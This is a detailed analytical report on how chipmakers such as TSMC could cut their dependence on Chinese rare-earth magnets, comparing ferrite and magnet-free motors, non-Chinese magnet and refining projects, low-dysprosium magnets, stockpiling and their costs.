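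In such comparisons, the motors' size and current can matter as much as their design. *A New Switched Reluctance Motor with Embedded Permanent Magnets for Transportation Electrification* (2024) reports torque of 10.5 newton-metres per litre for another tested hybrid, against 3.8 to 6.9 for the motors it was compared with. Most of those motors were less than half its size and some ran at lower currents, so the researchers also compared torque per litre for each ampere. On that measure the hybrid's lead was much smaller, at 1.3 against 0.6 to 1.1.

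A wound-field motor replaces the magnets on the rotor with a coil that carries a steady current. Its torque is proportional to the product of the rotor and stator currents, and the controller can adjust both. Binder puts the practical limit on any motor's gap field at not much more than 1 tesla, because the steel saturates, and a coil can reach that limit as well as neodymium magnets can. But the rotor coil produces heat constantly, and the motor has to transfer current to a spinning shaft. BMW and Renault have sold electric cars that use sliding carbon brushes for this, but the brushes shed dust as they wear, so few engineers would put them above an open wafer.

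The I2SM motor from the German car-parts maker ZF Friedrichshafen transfers power by induction, without contact. ZF says the technology is ready for mass production and could be in commercial electric vehicles within a few years, TrendForce reports. The extra parts fit in a car motor of a hundred kilowatts or more, but a one-kilowatt servo motor has much less room for them. ZF did not design the I2SM for use as a servo motor.

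### Iron-nitride magnets

Niron Magnetics' iron-nitride magnets are a different solution. The motor would still have a permanent magnet, so in principle the rest of it could stay much the same.

The compound, Fe₁₆N₂, is very strongly magnetic but resists demagnetisation less well than the rare-earth compounds. A magnet with a remanence of 1 tesla could in theory reach an energy product of about 200 kilojoules per cubic metre, five times that of ferrite, but it would have to withstand an opposing field of about 400 kiloamperes per metre. If it can't, the current in the motor's coils may partly demagnetise it the first time the motor runs under a heavy load.

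*The 2014 Magnetism Roadmap* (2014), a survey by magnetism researchers, called the promotion of iron-nitrogen magnets "questionable" for this reason and because the compound is metastable, meaning it tends to turn into something else. Ferrite makers bake their powder at more than 1,100 °C to get a dense, solid magnet. Fe₁₆N₂ breaks down far below that temperature, so Niron needs another way to compact it. Researchers are still trying to improve the material itself, and *Optimizing α''-Fe16N2 as permanent magnet via alloying* (2025) looks at doing so by adding other elements.

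Niron has a pilot plant in Minneapolis, is building a larger one in nearby Sartell and aims to make 1,500 tons of magnets a year by 2028, TrendForce reports. Their first commercial use is due in 2026, in high-end speakers from a European manufacturer. Speakers are less demanding than motors because a speaker's coil moves only slightly and makes a weak magnetic field, whereas a servo motor's coils can produce a strong field opposing the magnets' own while the motor is hot.

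The planned output of iron nitride magnets would be less than 1% of the world's production of neodymium magnets, but a chipmaker needs little. A thousand overhead vehicles with two kilograms of magnets each would need 2 tonnes, or perhaps 4 if iron nitride turned out half as effective. The obstacle for TSMC is that a magnet's use in a loudspeaker is almost no guide to how well it will last in a robot, and TSMC would need years of motor tests to find out.

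Other new magnets are further from use. The 2025 search for rare-earth-free magnets found a zinc-iron compound with an energy product of 264 kilojoules per cubic metre. This would be an excellent result, but the figure was calculated, not measured on an actual magnet.

### From pumps to overhead vehicles

The large pumps and fans that keep a fab running are the easiest machines to convert, and many already have induction motors. They stay in one place, run at steady speeds and don't have to stop at an exact angle. The main drawback of giving up magnets is higher electricity use. If a pump needs 5 kilowatts at the shaft and a new motor is 89% efficient instead of 92%, it draws about 180 watts more. Over a year of continuous running, that comes to about 1,600 kilowatt-hours, or $160 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Conveyors have similar requirements, though they start and stop more often.

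Turbomolecular pumps are an exception, again because of heat in a vacuum. An induction motor is a poor choice because its rotor heats itself. A steel reluctance rotor would stay cooler, but it would have to withstand the high speed. Supplying enough torque is not the difficulty, since a motor that delivers 300 watts at 30,000 revolutions a minute needs only about 0.1 newton-metres. A 24-millilitre rotor can supply that even at a low shear stress of 2 kilopascals.

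Motors without rare earths look feasible for overhead vehicles too. A loaded vehicle weighing 150 kilograms needs a force of 300 newtons to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. If its wheels are 10 centimetres across, that takes a torque of 15 newton-metres. The hoist needs about 4 newton-metres if it winds its belts onto a drum 6 centimetres across. Both torques are within the range of ABB's ferrite motors. However, the weights and wheel sizes are assumptions, and a real vehicle also has to climb slopes, take curves and fit between other vehicles on the rail.

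The extra weight is probably a minor problem. If the vehicle's neodymium motors weigh 12 kilograms in total and ferrite ones weigh 2.3 times as much, the vehicle gains about 16 kilograms, or a tenth of its loaded weight. It then needs about 10% more force to accelerate, and the rail has to carry more. If the ferrite motors use concentrated flux and weigh 1.5 times as much as the neodymium ones, the vehicle gains only 6 kilograms. Fitting the larger motors in the housing may be harder than carrying their weight.

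The switched reluctance motor is at a disadvantage here because it delivers torque in pulses. One with 12 stator teeth, 8 rotor teeth and three sets of coils gives 24 pulses per turn. At 5 metres a second, the vehicle's wheels turn about 16 times a second, producing roughly 380 pulses a second, which the vehicle's mass largely smooths out. As the vehicle slows to 5 centimetres a second to stop above a machine, the pulse rate falls to about four a second, passing through any frequency in between at which the carrier or its wafers rattle. Careful control of the current can flatten the pulses, but ferrite and synchronous reluctance motors are smoother to begin with.

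### Robots, linear motors and the wafer stage

A wafer weighs only about 130 grams, so most of the weight a loading robot moves is its own arm. If the motors sit in a fixed base and drive the arm through belts, they can be heavier as long as they fit. A motor in the elbow has to accelerate with the arm, so making it heavier also requires a larger motor in the base. Heavier ferrite motors should therefore suit robots with all their motors in the base better than robots with a motor in the elbow.

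Vacuum robots are harder because a metal wall separates the coils from the rotor. If the wall widens the gap from 0.5 to 1.5 millimetres, the earlier formula gives a loss of about 15% in the gap field for magnets 5 millimetres thick, whether they are neodymium or ferrite. According to the MIT notes, the field of a motor with surface magnets is not very sensitive to the width of the gap. A reluctance motor is much more sensitive, because its torque is roughly inversely proportional to the gap until its steel saturates. Tripling the gap therefore leaves it with a third of the torque at the same current. A wider gap also weakens an induction motor, since its coils have to magnetise the whole gap. A ferrite motor is thus a better prospect for a vacuum robot than a motor without magnets, though ferrite is still much weaker than neodymium.

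Unlike a rotating motor, a linear motor has a long part and a short part, and either can hold the magnets. If the magnets are along the track, the vehicle carries the coils and needs a power supply. If they are in the vehicle, the coils lie along the track, with electronics to switch them on as the vehicle passes. If a track needed 3 kilograms of magnets per metre, a fab with 5 kilometres of it would need 15 tonnes, while a thousand vehicles carrying 2 kilograms each would need 2 tonnes. To remove rare earths from the track, an operator would have to rebuild all 5 kilometres, but it could convert vehicles one at a time.

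The track could also be made without magnets. In a linear induction motor, it is a metal plate, usually aluminium on steel, and in a linear reluctance motor, it is a toothed steel bar. Kirtley mentions linear motors in equipment handling and amusement rides, and large linear induction machines for launching aircraft. The aircraft launchers show that a motor without magnets in its track can produce plenty of force. But chip-factory equipment has to stop within a fraction of a millimetre, which a roller coaster does not, and an induction track wastes power as heat in the plate.

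Nanometre positioning is the most difficult duty by far. Take the wafer stage with a 20-kilogram moving part that needs 980 newtons to accelerate at 5 g. Suppose its controller can correct errors up to 200 times a second. To a small disturbance, the stage then behaves as if a very stiff spring held it in place, with a stiffness of about

m × (2πf)² = 20 × (2π × 200)² ≈ 32 million newtons per metre

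A stray force of 0.03 newtons, about 0.003% of the force that accelerates the stage, is enough to move it by one nanometre, so even a tiny error in the motor's force matters. In a permanent-magnet motor with no iron around its coils, force is almost exactly proportional to current, and there is no cogging, the uneven force caused by magnets pulling on iron. Reluctance motors have neither advantage, since their force varies with the square of the current and with the exact position of the steel. Researchers have studied reluctance actuators for very short movements in lithography because they produce high force, but they require elaborate correction.

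Ferrite would keep the proportional force but lose about two-thirds of the field. As in the first linear-motor example, the coils would produce nine times the heat for the same push, right beside a part that must not expand. Thicker ferrite wouldn't solve this because of the 0.4-tesla limit, and it would add weight to the moving part if the magnets are mounted there. For these stages, neodymium magnets from outside China, perhaps made without heavy rare earths, are a much more realistic remedy than motors without rare earths.

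TSMC reportedly asked about factory automation, so it may have chosen the easier part of the problem. Ferrite looks like the best all-round substitute for rare-earth magnets there. An equipment maker could keep the same kind of controller and smooth motion, and would mainly have to find more room for the motor.

### What a fab would test

A changed machine has to pass qualification before a fab uses it in production. A motor that meets its specifications on a laboratory bench can still fail, because qualification also covers its effects on the wafers and the machines around it.

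The first requirement is cleanliness. Testers run the machine under a particle counter, often for days, to look for dust from bearings, cables and brakes. A hotter motor can also make glues and plastics give off vapours that settle on a wafer. Ferrite is a brittle ceramic, so motor makers have to seal it in, as they already do with neodymium magnets because those corrode. Air currents around a warm motor may also matter if they carry particles from the ceiling into the clean air below.

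Vibration tests have to cover a wafer's whole route, because a motor that runs smoothly at full speed may rattle the carrier as it slows down or disturb a sensitive instrument on the other side of a wall. Engineers would measure the vibration with the carrier full and empty, since the weight of the wafers changes the frequencies at which the carrier shakes.

Reliability takes longest to prove. If no motor fails during a test, a standard rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that the yearly failure rate is below 3 / N, where N is the number of motors multiplied by the years each one ran. To show that a new motor fails no more often than the 3% a year assumed earlier, a company needs 100 motor-years without a failure, for example 200 motors running for six months. For a rate of 1%, it needs 300 motor-years. Six months of testing reveals little about failures in year five, so engineers also run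 some motors at higher loads and temperatures to age them faster.

The software also has to change. A controller uses figures for the motor's torque per ampere, resistance and inertia, and the wrong values can make a vehicle overshoot or oscillate. ABB advertises its ferrite motors as interchangeable with two of its other series, which probably saves a machine builder from redesigning the mount. But the controller still needs retuning, and the interchangeability helps only if the machine already has an ABB motor. A switch to a reluctance motor may require a new drive with new code. TSMC checks the cybersecurity of new equipment before letting it in, so the supplier may have to repeat that check.

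The cost of refitting depends more on what equipment has to stop during the work than on the price of the motors. Suppose a new motor and its drive together cost $1,500, and a fab has 1,000 vehicles with four motors each. The parts would cost $6 million, which is small compared with the more than $50 billion TSMC invests each year. If the fab can spare ten vehicles at a time and each refit takes two days, the job takes 200 days and production continues. A process tool, however, has to stop for refitting, and mechanics may have to open a vacuum chamber and then prove that the tool still works as before.

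A badly tuned hoist could drop a carrier of wafers, and the loss could far exceed the price of a new motor. If a finished wafer is worth $20,000, a carrier of 25 is worth $500,000, as much as the new motors for more than 80 vehicles. A production manager therefore has good reason to keep a working motor until the replacement has run for a long time somewhere else.

### The precedent of the Chinese tools

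TSMC has recently made a bigger change to its equipment for political reasons. The Decoder's *TSMC is removing all Chinese equipment from its 2-nm chip factories* reports, citing Nikkei Asia's sources, that the company decided to remove Chinese machines from its 2-nanometre production lines, then its newest. Its earlier lines had used etching machines from China's AMEC and equipment from Mattson Technology, an American firm that a Chinese investor bought in 2016. A proposed American law, the Chip EQUIP Act, would bar companies that receive federal money from buying equipment from such suppliers, and TSMC has factories in Arizona. TSMC was also reviewing its materials and chemicals for Chinese content.

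The same report shows how difficult such changes are. TSMC had tried to replace Chinese tools in its previous generation, 3 nanometres, but technical and economic risks hindered the effort. Replacing even non-critical parts can reduce the yield, the share of chips that work. TSMC finally acted when it was setting up a new generation of production and had to qualify every tool anyway.

Changing the motor in a ceiling vehicle looks easier in one respect than changing an etching machine. An etching machine acts directly on the wafer, so a small difference between two machines can ruin a chip. A ceiling vehicle only carries the wafer in a closed box, so the chip should come out the same if the new motor is clean and smooth enough.

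In other respects, a motor change is harder. When TSMC dropped AMEC, it could buy etching machines that used the same technology from established makers whose tools it already knew, such as Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. Switching to a ferrite or reluctance motor changes the technology inside a machine that another company designs, and the motor may come from a third company with which TSMC has no contract. TSMC can refuse to buy the vehicle, but it can't redesign the motor itself. An American or Japanese machine that replaces a Chinese tool may well contain Chinese magnets too.

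A new fab has to test its vehicles and robots before it opens, so that is the cheapest time to introduce a different motor. TSMC could specify ferrite motors for new fabs and leave its existing fabs unchanged. The existing fabs would then not have to share neodymium spares with the new ones. In the earlier example of two fabs sharing 180 spare motors, using ferrite motors in the new fab would make the stock last 18 months again instead of three.

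## How soon magnets from outside China could replace Chinese ones

Neodymium magnets from outside China would be most useful in wafer stages and other machines for which ferrite is too weak. Japanese factories already sell them, and chip factories need so few that some could probably switch now. Magnets for motors that run hot are harder to replace because they usually need dysprosium or terbium, and China separates nearly all of both. Most of the new plants that could ease this shortage are due between 2026 and 2030.

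### From ore to magnet

China has a larger share of the later production steps than of mining. The International Energy Agency's *Rare Earth Elements* (2026) gives figures for the four rare earths that matter most in neodymium magnets: neodymium, dysprosium, terbium and praseodymium, which is similar to neodymium and used alongside it.

| Step | What comes out | China's share in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
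| Mining | A mineral concentrate, or a solution washed out of clay | 60% |
| Separation | A pure oxide of each element | 91% |
| Metal and alloy making | Metal, then flakes of magnet alloy | About 90% (in 2020) |
| Magnet making | Sintered magnets, pressed from powder and baked | 94% |

The metal and alloy figure comes from an older US Department of Energy review. China's share of mining rises to about 69% if all rare earths are counted, based on figures a Taiwanese mining official gave in Taipei Times (2026).

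Twenty years ago China made only about half of the world's sintered magnets, and Japan made nearly all the rest. Japan's share has since fallen to around 5%, according to the IEA. An unnamed official told S&P Global that Japan makes about 15% of advanced rare-earth magnets and alloys. Both figures could be right, since Japanese companies concentrate on high-performance grades, which a precise motor is likely to need.

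China leads in the middle steps partly because its costs are lower. Rare-earth ore often contains thorium and uranium, so refining it leaves radioactive waste, which makes other countries reluctant to refine it, according to a Mizuho Bank study. Chinese miners also get rare earths cheaply as a by-product of mining iron ore. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* estimates that a refinery outside the leading producing countries costs 20% to over 150% more to build and about 50% more to run. Even so, the IEA found that China's share of rare-earth refining fell slightly between 2023 and 2025 as American and Malaysian plants produced more.

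Some magnet-making machinery is also hard to get. Few companies outside China supply the casters that make alloy flakes or the presses that align magnet powder, and delivery can take several years, according to the IEA. China's October 2025 controls, now suspended, would restrict exports of this equipment if reinstated.

### Why a magnet plant abroad can still need Chinese dysprosium

A magnet plant in Europe can have all the neodymium it needs and still be unable to make heat-resistant magnets. If it has D tonnes of dysprosium a year, and its heat-resistant grade contains a fraction d of dysprosium, the most it can make of that grade is

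M = D / d

Suppose the plant can press 1,000 tonnes of magnets a year from Australian neodymium, but can get only 6 tonnes of dysprosium. If a heat-resistant grade needs 3% dysprosium, the plant can make 200 tonnes of it (6 / 0.03), ignoring waste. It can use the rest of its capacity for grades without dysprosium, but those won't work in motors that run hot.

Opening more mines does not solve this by itself, because mines contain different rare earths. The ore at Mountain Pass in California, the main American mine, is rich in light rare earths such as neodymium but poor in heavy ones such as dysprosium and terbium. Much of the world's dysprosium and terbium comes from clays in southern China and Myanmar. The IEA estimates that the two countries mine about 83% of the world's supply of these two elements, with over 40% coming from Myanmar alone. Miners in Myanmar send their material to China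 for separation. Serra Verde, a Brazilian mine that also works clays rich in heavy rare earths, initially sold its concentrate to China too.

The United States imported all the heavy-rare-earth compounds and metals it used in 2025, according to *Rare Earths (Heavy)*, a summary for the US Geological Survey (Johnston, 2026). Shipping records for 2021 to 2024 trace all its terbium to China. Several American companies made small amounts, but none sustained commercial-scale production.

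Japan has its own magnet makers but still faces the same problem, as the reported halt in Chinese shipments of dysprosium and terbium showed in 2026. Its one important alternative is the Australian miner Lynas. In 2023 the trading house Sojitz and a Japanese government agency invested in Lynas in return for up to 65% of the dysprosium and terbium from its Mount Weld mine.

### The plants under way

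The capacities below are mostly the companies' own targets, and a new plant can take years to reach them.

| Project | Product | Scale | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lynas, Malaysia | Separated heavy rare earths | Up to 5,000 tonnes of feed a year in a new plant | First dysprosium in May 2025; new plant announced that October |
| MP Materials, California | Separated heavy rare earths | $150 million government loan | Start planned for 2026 |
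| Carester, France | Separated and recycled rare earths | About 600 tonnes of dysprosium and terbium oxides a year | Opening planned for late 2026 |
| Shin-Etsu, Japan | Refined rare earths | At least ¥35 billion | Plan reported in June 2026 |
| MP Materials, Texas | Magnets | About 1,000 tonnes a year at first, 10,000 with a second plant | First magnets in 2025; second plant due in 2028 |
| eVAC, South Carolina | Magnets | About 2,000 tonnes a year | Opened in late 2025 |
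| Neo Performance Materials, Estonia | Magnets | About 2,000 tonnes a year | Opened in September 2025 |
| USA Rare Earth, South Carolina | Metal and magnets | $1.2 billion | Announced in June 2026 |
| REalloys, Utah | Refined heavy rare earths | 200-acre site | Lease terms signed in November 2026 |

The three magnet plants that have already started, in Texas, South Carolina and Estonia, have a combined initial capacity of about 5,000 tonnes a year. China exported 57,000 tonnes of rare-earth magnets in 2025, according to the IEA, so these plants could replace about 9% of its exports if they ran at full capacity and had the right materials.

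Carester's plant at Lacq could do more to make magnets for hot motors available than any of the magnet plants. TrendForce's *France and Japan to Build Europe's First Rare Earth Recycling Plant* (2025) reports that the plant is expected to be the largest Western producer of purified heavy rare earths. Its planned 600 tonnes of oxides contain about 520 tonnes of metal, enough for more than 17,000 tonnes of magnets with 3% heavy rare earths. Japanese investors have a long-term claim on about half of this output, which could help the Japanese companies that supply fabs. But most of the plant's heavy rare earths have to come from mining concentrates, so it needs a mine outside China to supply them.

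Shin-Etsu Chemical already smelts rare earths and makes magnets at Echizen, in Japan's Fukui Prefecture. Jiji Press' *Shin-Etsu Chemical to Build New Rare Earth Plant* reports that the company's new plant will be in the same prefecture and that the government will pay ¥17.5 billion of the cost. TechNews, citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, describes the investment as new refining equipment, so it addresses the shortage of refined material rather than adding a magnet factory. *Shin-Etsu plans rare earth plant in Japan to counter China supply curbs* (Wang, 2026) links the plant to materials for chipmaking equipment and electric cars. Building the plant in Japan will not by itself end the need for Chinese dysprosium, because the plant will also need a source of ore or concentrate.

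The American projects are at very different stages. TrendForce reports that USA Rare Earth has access to up to $1.6 billion under the CHIPS Act, a law meant to support American chipmaking. REalloys is much smaller, with $106.4 million in unrestricted cash in mid-November 2026 and quarterly revenue of about $400,000, according to *美軍基地擬建重稀土加工廠 鎖定國防磁鐵拚2030量產* (吳, 2026). The company plans to lease land from the US Army for a plant that would refine dysprosium and terbium, and expects neodymium and praseodymium metal from a Canadian partnership in early 2027. It aims to start making magnets in the United States by 2030.

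Chinese companies can build faster. China Northern Rare Earth and a partner plan a line that would make 10,000 tonnes of rare-earth alloy a year, according to Yicai's *China Northern Rare Earth to Build JV Plants for USD128 Million* (2026). It would cost $42 million and is due to be finished within a year. The IEA estimates that all the metal, alloy and magnet projects announced outside China by early 2026 would together produce material containing about 18,000 tonnes of rare earths a year by 2035. Mines outside China would by then produce over 50,000 tonnes, so much of their output might still go to China for processing.

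IEA projections suggest that the shortage outside China will last well into the 2030s. The IEA projects that demand for magnet rare earths outside China will rise by 50% by 2035. Existing plants and their planned expansions would meet about half of that demand in mining, a quarter in refining and well under a fifth in magnets. The forecast covers the whole world economy, however, and a chipmaker needs only a tiny part of the supply.

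### Recycling

Recycling needs no new mine, but recyclers have to collect enough old magnets. Those in China can use clean scrap from the country's many magnet factories. Elsewhere they mostly have to take apart used products, which is why a consultant told S&P Global that recycling capacity outside China is "minuscule" by comparison. If a hard drive yields 15 grams of magnets, the 2 tonnes assumed earlier for a thousand overhead vehicles would take about 130,000 drives. The recycler would also lose some material and might need to add dysprosium, because hard drives run cool and their magnets contain little of it.

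Larger projects are on the way. Apple has a $500 million agreement with MP Materials that includes recycled magnets. ReElement Technologies, an American company, and South Korea's Posco International plan a rare-earth processing plant that they hope will reach a capacity of 3,000 tonnes a year in the second half of 2027. ReElement separates the elements by chromatography, in which they travel through a column of material at different speeds. The company, which has a commercial interest in the claim, says this method can match the cheapest Chinese producers.

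The IEA estimates that recycling could reduce the need for newly mined rare earths by up to 35%, but not until 2050. Electric cars and wind turbines contain many more magnets than hard drives, and most of those cars and turbines have years of use left.

### Taiwan's pilot line

The planned Taiwanese line may supply useful materials but will not make magnets. Economy Minister Kung Ming-hsin announced the three-year target for the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) in February 2026. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan plans rare earth pilot-scale production line* (2026) adds that ITRI had already completed trial technology, originally designed to meet about a third of demand.

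In October 2026, the Taiwanese news site Ripple published a machine-made summary of two news reports that gave a later date. ITRI would build a demonstration plant in an industrial zone, with a target of 500 tonnes of rare-earth oxides a year by the end of 2030. The February target could refer to an earlier stage of the same project, but 2030 is the safer date for anyone counting on half of Taiwan's supply. Recycling costs and pollution control are still problems. TaiwanPlus' *Taiwan Looks at Refining US Rare Earths Amid Supply Push* reports that experts doubted even the more modest aim of meeting a third of demand by 2030.

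If 500 tonnes is half of demand, total demand is about 1,000 tonnes of oxides a year. That total probably covers only the materials Taiwanese factories buy, not the rare earths inside imported motors and robots, and much of it may be cerium oxide for polishing. The 500 tonnes could therefore supply anything from no magnets, if it were all cerium oxide, to about 1,400 tonnes of magnets, if it were all neodymium and praseodymium oxides containing about 430 tonnes of metal.

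Taiwan also lacks significant rare-earth deposits. Its mining agency planned to visit Texas, Wyoming and California in the second half of 2026 to assess possible sources, according to Taipei Times. The government hopes to refine American material in Taiwan, Arab News reports. TSMC would still need companies to turn the refined oxide into metal, alloy and magnets. Many of its equipment suppliers buy their motors in Japan, so a new refinery in Fukui could be more useful to them than one in Taiwan.

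### Magnets with little or no heavy rare earth

A manufacturer can use much less dysprosium by putting it only near the surfaces of the magnet's grains. In the common method, grain boundary diffusion, the manufacturer coats a finished magnet with dysprosium or terbium and heats it. The metal seeps in along the boundaries between grains and magnetically hardens the outer shell of each grain.

For a round grain of diameter a with a shell of thickness t, the shell's share of the volume is

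1 − (1 − 2t / a)³

If a grain is 5 micrometres across and its shell is 0.3 micrometres thick, the shell takes up about 32% of the grain's volume. Enriching only the shell therefore takes about a third as much dysprosium as enriching the whole grain, so a magnet that would have needed 3% dysprosium needs only 1%. The plant with 6 tonnes of dysprosium could then make 600 tonnes of heat-resistant magnets instead of 200.

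The National (2025) says the method reduces the use of dysprosium and terbium without compromising performance, which is fair for thin magnets, such as those on a small servo motor. In a thick magnet, these metals penetrate only the outer few millimetres and leave the middle less protected. The method is also hard to adopt outside China because patents cover much of it and only one company outside China supplies the equipment, which reportedly costs more than ten times as much, according to the IEA.

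Other magnets contain no heavy rare earths. Japan's Daido Steel makes one by pressing and deforming hot alloy. Its grains are a few tenths of a micrometre across, roughly a tenth of the usual size, which makes it harder for a reversed magnetic region to form and spread. TrendForce reports that Daido's magnets perform about as well as conventional ones and are already used in chipmaking equipment and some Honda hybrid motors. This is better evidence for TSMC than most of the new projects offer, because the magnets have already worked in its own industry, but it does not show that they can replace every high-temperature grade.

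An engineer can also keep the motor cooler. An ordinary neodymium magnet keeps about 64% of its room-temperature coercivity at 80 °C, compared with 40% at 120 °C. In a room at 22 °C, running the motor at 80 °C instead of 120 °C means cutting its temperature rise from 98 degrees to 58. Heat grows with the square of the current, so the current has to fall by about 23%. A motor about 30% longer can produce the same torque with that lower current, which is a much smaller change than the 2.3-fold increase in rotor volume calculated earlier for ferrite.

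The Epoch Times' Taiwanese edition reported in September 2026 that Taiwan's economics ministry has six projects on critical minerals, including work on motors without heavy rare earths.

These options differ under the April 2025 controls:

| Magnet | Licence needed to leave China now? |
|---|---|
| Neodymium with dysprosium throughout | Yes |
| Neodymium with dysprosium at the grain boundaries | Yes, since 1% is ten times the reported threshold |
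| Fine-grained neodymium without heavy rare earths | No |
| Plain neodymium in a cooler motor | No |
| Neodymium with holmium instead of dysprosium | No, but the suspended October controls cover it |

Using less dysprosium helps magnet makers outside China make a limited supply last longer, but Chinese magnets with less of it still need an export licence. Removing it altogether avoids the licence requirement, though some Chinese magnets without dysprosium also seem to have been delayed in 2025.

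Japan has reduced its dependence this way before. After the 2010 dispute, its government and companies worked on using less rare earth, and the country's demand fell to 30% below its 2010 level, according to the IEA. That figure covers all rare earths, including those for products that may have gone out of use anyway, so it doesn't measure how much magnet makers cut their use.

### How much a chipmaker needs

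No public figure exists for how many tonnes of magnets chip factories use. The IEA divides demand among electric cars, wind turbines, industrial equipment and other uses, but does not list chip equipment separately. TSMC and its main suppliers do not publish the amount either.

Even by a deliberately generous estimate, equipment for new fabs needs only about 140 tonnes of magnets a year, or about 0.25% of China's magnet exports in 2025. This assumes that the world equips 20 large fabs a year, each with 1,000 overhead vehicles containing 2 kilograms of magnets each, 2,000 robots containing 1 kilogram each and 30 lithography machines containing 100 kilograms each, for a total of 7 tonnes per fab. An electric car's motor needs 2 to 4 kilograms, so at the midpoint 140 tonnes would supply about 47,000 electric cars, compared with the more than 17 million sold worldwide in 2024.

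Chipmakers can also pay more. Neal Dingmann, an analyst at the investment bank William Blair, told S&P Global that American customers would have to pay three times as much for domestic rare earths, "so they're not going to do that". But tripling the price of the whole magnet adds only $400 to the overhead vehicle in the earlier example, or $400,000 for a thousand vehicles. Europe's higher dysprosium prices would add even less. Dysprosium oxide averaged $239 a kilogram in 2025, according to Johnston, and the IEA reports that European prices for dysprosium and terbium were around five times China's in 2026. A vehicle whose magnets contain 3% dysprosium needs about 70 grams of oxide, so paying five times as much adds less than $70.

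Small orders can be unattractive to magnet makers at almost any price. A carmaker that builds 500,000 electric cars a year might need 1,500 tonnes of magnets, three-quarters of the output of a 2,000-tonne plant, and the plant's owner can borrow against a long contract with the carmaker. A company that makes motors for a chip factory might want only 500 kilograms of a particular shape. If the tools and trials for a new shape cost $50,000, they add about three cents a kilogram to the carmaker's order and $100 a kilogram to the motor maker's.

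Governments may also get magnets before chipmakers do. The US Army would have a preferential right to buy the output of REalloys' Utah plant, although it has not promised to buy any. Other American projects have government loans or defence customers, so a foreign chipmaker cannot assume they will have magnets to spare in a shortage.

TSMC does not usually buy the magnets itself, and the companies that do may prefer cheaper Chinese ones. TSMC could ask them to use a particular magnet from outside China and agree to pay the difference in price. Several chipmakers could also pool their orders through shared suppliers, which would give a magnet maker a larger contract and fewer shapes to produce.

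### Comparing the remedies

The times below are rough estimates. They assume that testing goes well and that a supplier accepts the order.

| Remedy | Time | Extra cost | Performance | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock Chinese magnets | Months, if licences come through | Low | Unchanged | Everything, once the stock runs out |
| Use plain Chinese magnets in cooler motors | About a year | A somewhat larger motor | Similar, with more weight | A broader Chinese ban or slow customs checks |
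| Buy magnets without heavy rare earths from Japan | Months to a year or more | A higher magnet price | Close to conventional magnets | Neodymium, if the metal is Chinese |
| Buy heat-resistant magnets outside China | Small lots now; wider supply around 2028 to 2030 | Perhaps three times the magnet price | Unchanged | Dysprosium and terbium, until other sources grow |
| Switch to ferrite motors | One to three years | Redesign and testing | Heavier or hotter | Other parts of the machine that contain rare earths |

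Changing the magnet's source is usually quicker than changing the motor, but the motor maker still has to test the new magnet's strength, resistance to demagnetisation when hot, dimensions and coating. A magnet that is slightly too weak changes the motor's torque, and one that is slightly too thick can hit the coils. Charles Altshuler, who runs the mining company Globe Metals & Mining, told S&P Global that "processing, refining and qualification" are the real constraint, particularly for magnets that work at high temperatures.

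The remedies also protect against different Chinese restrictions. A plain Chinese magnet avoids today's licence rule but would be no help if Beijing stopped all magnet exports. A Japanese magnet made with Chinese neodymium would still be available if Beijing banned exports of finished magnets, but not if it banned exports of neodymium. It could also need Chinese permission under the October rules if it contained controlled Chinese material. A ferrite motor avoids these problems, but a fab would have to wait for the redesign.

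A stock of magnets could cover that wait at very little cost. In the earlier example of a fab with 1,000 vehicles, ten motors fail each month. At half a kilogram of magnets per motor, two years of repairs would take 120 kilograms, worth $12,000 at $100 a kilogram. Another 600 kilograms, worth $60,000, would equip the second fab's 300 vehicles. The motor maker would have to order the right shapes in advance, and would need a licence for a larger quantity than usual if the magnets were heat-resistant ones from China. Building up the stock would therefore be easiest before a shortage begins.
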